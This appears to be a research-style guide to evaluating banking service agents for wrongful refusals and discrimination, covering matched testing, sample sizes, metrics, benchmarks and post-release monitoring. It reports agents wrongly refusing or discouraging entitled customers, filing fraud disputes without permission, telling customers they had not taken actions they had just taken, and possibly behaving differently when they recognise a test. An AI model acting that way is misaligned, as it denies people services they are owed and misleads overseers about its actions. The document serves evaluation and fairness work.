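*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) used contrasting cases like these to test agents in a simulated bank. EU law lets borrowers withdraw from a consumer loan within 14 days, so the test included loans that customers had signed 5, 13, 14, 15 and 30 days earlier. The customers gave dates, and the agents had to count the days. They often got this wrong, and processing a withdrawal that the bank's manual didn't allow was the most common error in the whole test.

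The test also needs cases in which the agent should neither serve nor refuse the customer yet. In Luis Moreno's application, for example, his name matched a listing that gave only a year of birth, and a birth certificate could show whether he was the person listed. If the bank has already seen the certificate and the birthplace matches the listing, the agent should only escalate. The test should also include cases in which asking a question would be pointless, and the agent should lose marks for asking it.

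Lawyers should label the cases, ideally with two working independently. For each case, they should record the acceptable and forbidden responses, the rule, the jurisdiction and the date they checked the rule. The date matters because the law can change. Until July 21, 2026, for example, Regulation B could require a lender to justify refusing everyone who lives on part-time wages. If the lawyers still disagree after discussing a case, the bank can accept escalation as the right answer or leave the case out of the score.

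### Testing matched customers

To look for discrimination, a tester changes a fact that should make no difference, such as the customer's name. Fair-housing groups have long done this with people. In the paired tests that HUD describes, two testers pose as applicants with equivalent social and economic characteristics who differ only in a trait such as race, disability or marital status. Each tester independently records what the housing provider said. According to Aranda and Sewell's *Fair Housing Testing*, the method began as an enforcement tool, and HUD has funded research with it since the late 1970s.

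The closest precedent for testing a lender's chatbot is a study of mortgage lenders that the Urban Institute, a research organisation, carried out for HUD. Testers asked about loans before applying, to see whether Black and Hispanic testers got the same treatment and information as white testers with roughly equivalent finances. A chatbot that discourages people also does so before they apply.

Chatbots are much cheaper to test than loan officers. A national HUD study used 8,000 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas, according to PRRAC's *New report demonstrates persistence of housing discrimination but understates the true extent*. Liu and colleagues sent 168,000 prompts about renting and buying homes to GPT-4. They varied details such as race, gender and source of income, and reported racial steering. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) describes that work and a later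 study of seven models, in which steering varied substantially among four cities. A lender should therefore test its agent in each market it serves.

A program can send an agent exactly the same words under two names, whereas two human testers never behave identically. The agent may still answer differently because a language model's output varies from run to run, so the tester should also send each message twice under the same name. If 3% of those identical pairs end differently, a 3% rate of disagreement between two names may be chance. It becomes suspicious if the same name gets the worse result in most of the disagreements.

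Testing dialects takes more work, since swapping a few words doesn't capture how people write. Speakers of the dialect should write the messages, and lawyers should check that the facts haven't changed.

When testing how an agent treats customers with access needs, the tester should compare whether each customer got the account, how long it took and how many steps each had to complete. Identical treatment is the wrong goal for these customers, because an agent that sends a blind applicant the same video check as everyone else shuts her out.

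### How many conversations a test needs

Refusals of lawful customers may be rare, so small tests miss large differences. Suppose an agent refuses 2% of one group and 4% of another. If the tester uses different conversations for each group, the number needed per group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96] / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140.

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so the test would show a difference 5% of the time if none existed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test would detect this difference four times in five. With 200 conversations per group, the test would miss the difference about four times in five, even though one group's refusal rate is twice the other's. Distinguishing a 2% refusal rate from a 3% rate takes about 3,800 conversations per group.

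Matched pairs can reduce these numbers, because both customers bring the agent the same problem. Suppose the agent refuses only the first customer in 0.5% of pairs and only the second in 2.5%. The difference is again two percentage points, but about 590 pairs are enough, which is 1,180 conversations instead of 2,280.

Testers learn more about an agent's refusal rate by writing new scenarios than by repeating the same ones many times, because an agent that refuses a scenario once will tend to refuse it again. Suppose a tester runs 100 scenarios 12 times each. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.3, the 1,200 conversations provide only as much information about the refusal rate as 1,200 / (1 + 11 × 0.3), or about 280, independent ones.

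### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Wrongful-refusal rate | Share of entitled customers whom the agent denied, delayed or discouraged |
| Soft-refusal share | Share of those wrongful refusals in which the agent never said no |
| Wrongful-service rate | Share of forbidden customers whom the agent served |
| Average cost | Cost of all errors, questions and escalations, divided by the number of customers, at several values of R and S |
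| Group gap | Difference in wrongful-refusal rates between groups with matched cases |
| Time to a human decision | Time from escalation until someone with authority decides |
| Notice accuracy | Share of conversations requiring a notice in which the agent triggered one with the true reason |

Each error rate needs its own denominator. If a bank divides its cases of wrongful service by all its customers, almost any agent will look safe, because forbidden customers are rare.

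The bank should report waiting times for the slowest tenth of cases as well as the median. It should also count customers who gave up before receiving a decision, since leaving them out can make waits look shorter than they are. To check a notice, the evaluator should compare the reason it gives with the record of what produced the decision, not with the agent's explanation.

### Two agents with the same accuracy

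Suppose a bank tests two agents on 500 customers who are entitled to service and 500 whom it is forbidden to serve. The cautious agent wrongly refuses 45 and wrongly serves 5. The lenient agent wrongly refuses 15 and wrongly serves 35. Both make 50 mistakes, so both are 95% accurate.

The next table gives the average cost per customer when a wrongful refusal costs $1,000 and the cost of wrongful service varies. It covers the test's equal mix first, then a bank where two customers in a thousand are forbidden.

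| Cost of wrongful service | Test mix: cautious | Test mix: lenient | Real mix: cautious | Real mix: lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $50 | $50 | $90 | $30 |
| $9,000 | $90 | $330 | $90 | $31 |
| $90,000 | $495 | $3,165 | $92 | $43 |
| $900,000 | $4,545 | $31,515 | $108 | $156 |

At $9,000, the cautious agent looks far better on the test, but with real customers it would cost the bank almost three times as much as the other agent, because it refuses 9% of entitled customers and nearly every real customer is entitled. With the real mix of customers, it becomes cheaper only when wrongful service costs about 500 times as much as wrongful refusal. A bank that chose an agent by its test cost alone would probably pick the wrong one.

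An agent that serves a confirmed sanctions match should still fail the evaluation, whatever its average cost.

### Existing tests of service agents

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of how well service agents follow policy. It simulates a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written policy while using tools to change records. The agent passes if the final database matches the single correct result and its messages contain any required information.

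In tau-bench, an agent that wrongly refuses a refund fails the task because the refund is missing from the database. But tau-bench doesn't report such refusals separately from other failures. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass despite breaking the policy, for example by processing a return that the customer never confirmed.

When refusal is the right answer, tau-bench can reward an agent for doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a customer who wants a refund for a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and explain why it can't give a refund, but an agent that ends the conversation immediately also passes, because the database is unchanged either way. The paper found that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. An evaluation of refusals therefore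 has to check what the agent told the customer.

Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of consistency, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 trials, 15 of the 28 possible pairs of trials contain two successes, so its pass^2 for that task is 54%. The measure is useful for refusals because a customer's access to an account shouldn't depend on when she asks.

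In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 84.5% in retail, 90.7% in airline and 99.4% in telephone support on the corrected Japanese version that Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) present in *J-tau*. They also found that about a tenth of the original retail and airline tasks were invalid. For example, some instructions didn't say which of several payment cards the customer wanted to use, so the agent had to guess.

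Yano and colleagues also corrected a scoring error. When a model kept returning empty replies, tau-bench treated this as a technical fault and left the attempt out of the score, even though an empty reply is a refusal to the customer. The small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.3% on the airline tasks under that rule, but only 28.7% once empty replies counted as failures.

A successor called tau-trait varies how customers behave to test whether agents serve them equally well. *CAST* (2026) describes its 218 tasks, which extend to telephone services and remote healthcare. *CAST*, too, scores agents by task success.

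*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), another successor, covers banking with 97 tasks in which agents must find the relevant rules among about 700 documents. Some tasks test whether an agent correctly refuses an ineligible request, but the score again depends on the final database. The best model completed 25.5% of the tasks at launch in March. Qwen3.8 Max now leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%.

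Agents sometimes fail by doing more than the customer asked. *τ-knowledge*, from Sierra, the company behind these tests, describes, for example, agents that ordered a replacement card as requested but also filed a fraud dispute without permission.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the result and the procedure separately. Under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments, a bank that wants written confirmation of a customer's spoken error report must say so and tell her where to send it. An agent that files the dispute without giving her this information reaches the right result but fails on procedure. In 840 runs by seven models, 69.3% reached the right result, but only 13.8% also followed the required procedure. In banking, the figures were 94.3% and 5.7%. CXBench counts a wrongful refusal as a failed result, along with every other reason for not finishing the task.

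The complaint-handling simulation in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) used 2,500 complaints about businesses such as airlines, hotels and shops. A language model rated how fairly the agent treated the customer, how fair the process was and whether the remedy was appropriate. The simulation has no detailed company policies, so it can't show whether an agent denied something the customer was owed.

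It does record how many customers abandoned the conversation, a useful sign of soft refusal. In airline complaints, 5% of customers gave up on GPT-5 and 46% on GPT-4o mini. Ng and colleagues also found that agents offered money too soon. In 92% of complaints, Qwen3-32B made an offer in its first reply, when customers had revealed less than a fifth of the relevant information. A bank's agent that did this might pay a customer $50 for her trouble without finding out whether the bank had wrongly frozen her account.

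Of these tests, Huyut's comes closest to what a bank needs, because it counts forbidden actions and missed duties separately. Four open models, with extended reasoning switched off, handled 156 cases under each of five set-ups. With a standard set-up, 9.6% of conversations contained a violation and 1.6% contained an over-refusal, which means the agent failed to do something required, such as escalating a case or granting a refund that was due. When a second copy of the same model reviewed each action and message first, violations fell to 6.4% and over-refusals stayed about the same, at 1.4%.

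| Test | Is wrongful denial scored? | Recent result |
|---|---|---|
| tau-bench | Only as a failed task | Claude Fable 5 completed 84.5% to 99.4%, depending on the domain, in Yano and colleagues' version |
| Banking tasks by Shi and colleagues | Only as a failed task | Best model completes 51.3% |
| CXBench | Only as a failed result | 13.8% of runs pass on both result and procedure |
| Complaint simulation by Ng and colleagues | No | GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro score highest |
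| Huyut's simulated bank | Yes, together with other missed duties | 9.6% violations and 1.6% over-refusals in the standard set-up |

Huyut's results also show that a bank needs to test the whole system it plans to use. One model got 93.6% of cases right with the reviewer but 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's policy instead of having it in its instructions. It ranked first among the four models in one set-up and last in the other. The bank should therefore repeat the evaluation whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the tools.

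### Where test results mislead

Simulated customers are too easy to serve. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that they volunteer all the relevant information, put up with the agent's mistakes and never get really frustrated. Agents succeeded with 63.6% of human users, but with up to 77.8% of simulated ones. A soft refusal may have little effect on an agent's score in a simulated test, because a simulated customer will patiently answer six needless questions.

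In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people from four countries try retail tasks from tau-bench with an agent based on GPT-4o. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those by Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the latter group had only 22 participants.

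The gap between the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with real people was also wider for Black participants, averaging 20.3 percentage points compared with 11.7 for white participants. A bank that tests only with simulated customers could therefore fail to notice which people its agent serves worst. Seshadri and colleagues used an old model and only 18 tasks, but their method is worth copying. A bank could have a few hundred real people of different ages and backgrounds try its agent before release.

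Labels can also be wrong. Software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed how CXBench translates legal rules into checks. A language model judged part of each run. On 120 runs that a human expert reviewed, the model agreed with the expert 88% of the time, but when it judged that a run had followed the procedure, the expert agreed in only about 70% of cases.

Labels can also fail to distinguish company policy from law. In Huyut's bank, the manual required agents to refuse complex investments to customers who failed a suitability check, but the EU directive requires only a warning. An agent that warned the customer and placed the order would have committed a violation in the test but not under that directive. A bank should therefore mark which refusals the law requires and which are its own policy.

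An agent may also recognise a test and behave more carefully than usual. Invented customers tend to have tidy stories, round sums and no spelling mistakes. Testers can base their cases on real conversations, with the personal details replaced, and compare test results with live ones. If the agent refuses 1% of lawful account applications in the test and 6% of similar ones in real use, the test is not measuring its normal behaviour.

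Even a realistic test provides little evidence about very rare errors. If an agent refuses all 300 confirmed sanctions matches in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. Since ordinary software can block confirmed matches, a bank would do better to test that software thoroughly than to rely on the agent's record.

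### Monitoring refusals after release

Complaints are the easiest way to learn about refusals, but they reveal only a small part of the problem. In Illinois, Liz Richardson complained about an AI leasing agent that turned away renters with housing vouchers, a form of government rent assistance. Her complaint led the fair-housing group Open Communities (2024) to investigate. Over six months, it found more than 100 automated replies that turned voucher holders away, according to WBEZ's *Lawsuit alleges AI was used to discriminate against renters using housing vouchers*.

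Reversals on appeal show which refusals a human considers mistaken. If staff overturn 40 of 80 appealed refusals, something is clearly wrong with the agent, but that doesn't mean half of all its refusals are mistaken. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case and know they were refused.

To estimate the overall rate of wrongful refusals, a bank has to review a random sample. It should draw the sample from all conversations that ended without the requested service, including abandoned chats and transfers, to catch soft refusals. Suppose 20,000 conversations a month end this way. If reviewers check 400 and find 12 wrongful refusals, the best estimate is 600 a month, with a plausible range of about 350 to 1,000. The bank also learns something about the people it turns away, which it otherwise wouldn't.

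Reviewers need the record of the agent's actions as well as the transcript. In about 26% of the violations in Huyut's test, the agent told the customer it had not done something it had just done. Typically, it processed a late loan withdrawal and then told the customer the deadline had passed. Anyone reading only the transcript would have recorded a correct refusal. The 26% figure depends on labels from two language models, though a human check largely agreed with them.

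### Test records in litigation

Outsiders can test a company's agent too. Spencer Fane's *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk* points out that testers can start chatbot conversations repeatedly and keep the transcripts, so they don't have to rely on anyone's memory. A plaintiff could use hundreds of matched transcripts to show that an agent treats customers differently depending on which of two names they give.

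Richardson and Open Communities sued the property manager, Harbor Group, and the software vendor, PERQ, in September 2023. Under the settlement, Harbor agreed not to reject voucher holders solely because of their source of income, according to Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement*. Harbor must also report voucher applications and denials in eight states to Open Communities for two years. PERQ accepted limits on its bots' replies. Lenders could keep similar figures voluntarily.

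A company's own tests can help or harm it in court. If a lender regularly tests whether its agent triggers notices, those tests would support its claim under Regulation B that a missed notice was an inadvertent error. But if a test found that the agent refused one group more often and the company ignored the result, a plaintiff could use it to show that the company knew. In a home loan case, a test of two equally accurate agents could also show that the lender had a less discriminatory alternative and didn't choose it.

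ECOA's protection for self-tests can cover matched test conversations, but probably not a monthly review of real refusals. Lenders should therefore get legal advice before they start testing, though skipping the tests wouldn't protect them from plaintiffs who run their own.

For each test and each live refusal, the company should record the model, its instructions, its tools and the version of the rules in force. Otherwise, if a customer sues two years later, it may be impossible to reconstruct the agent that refused her.
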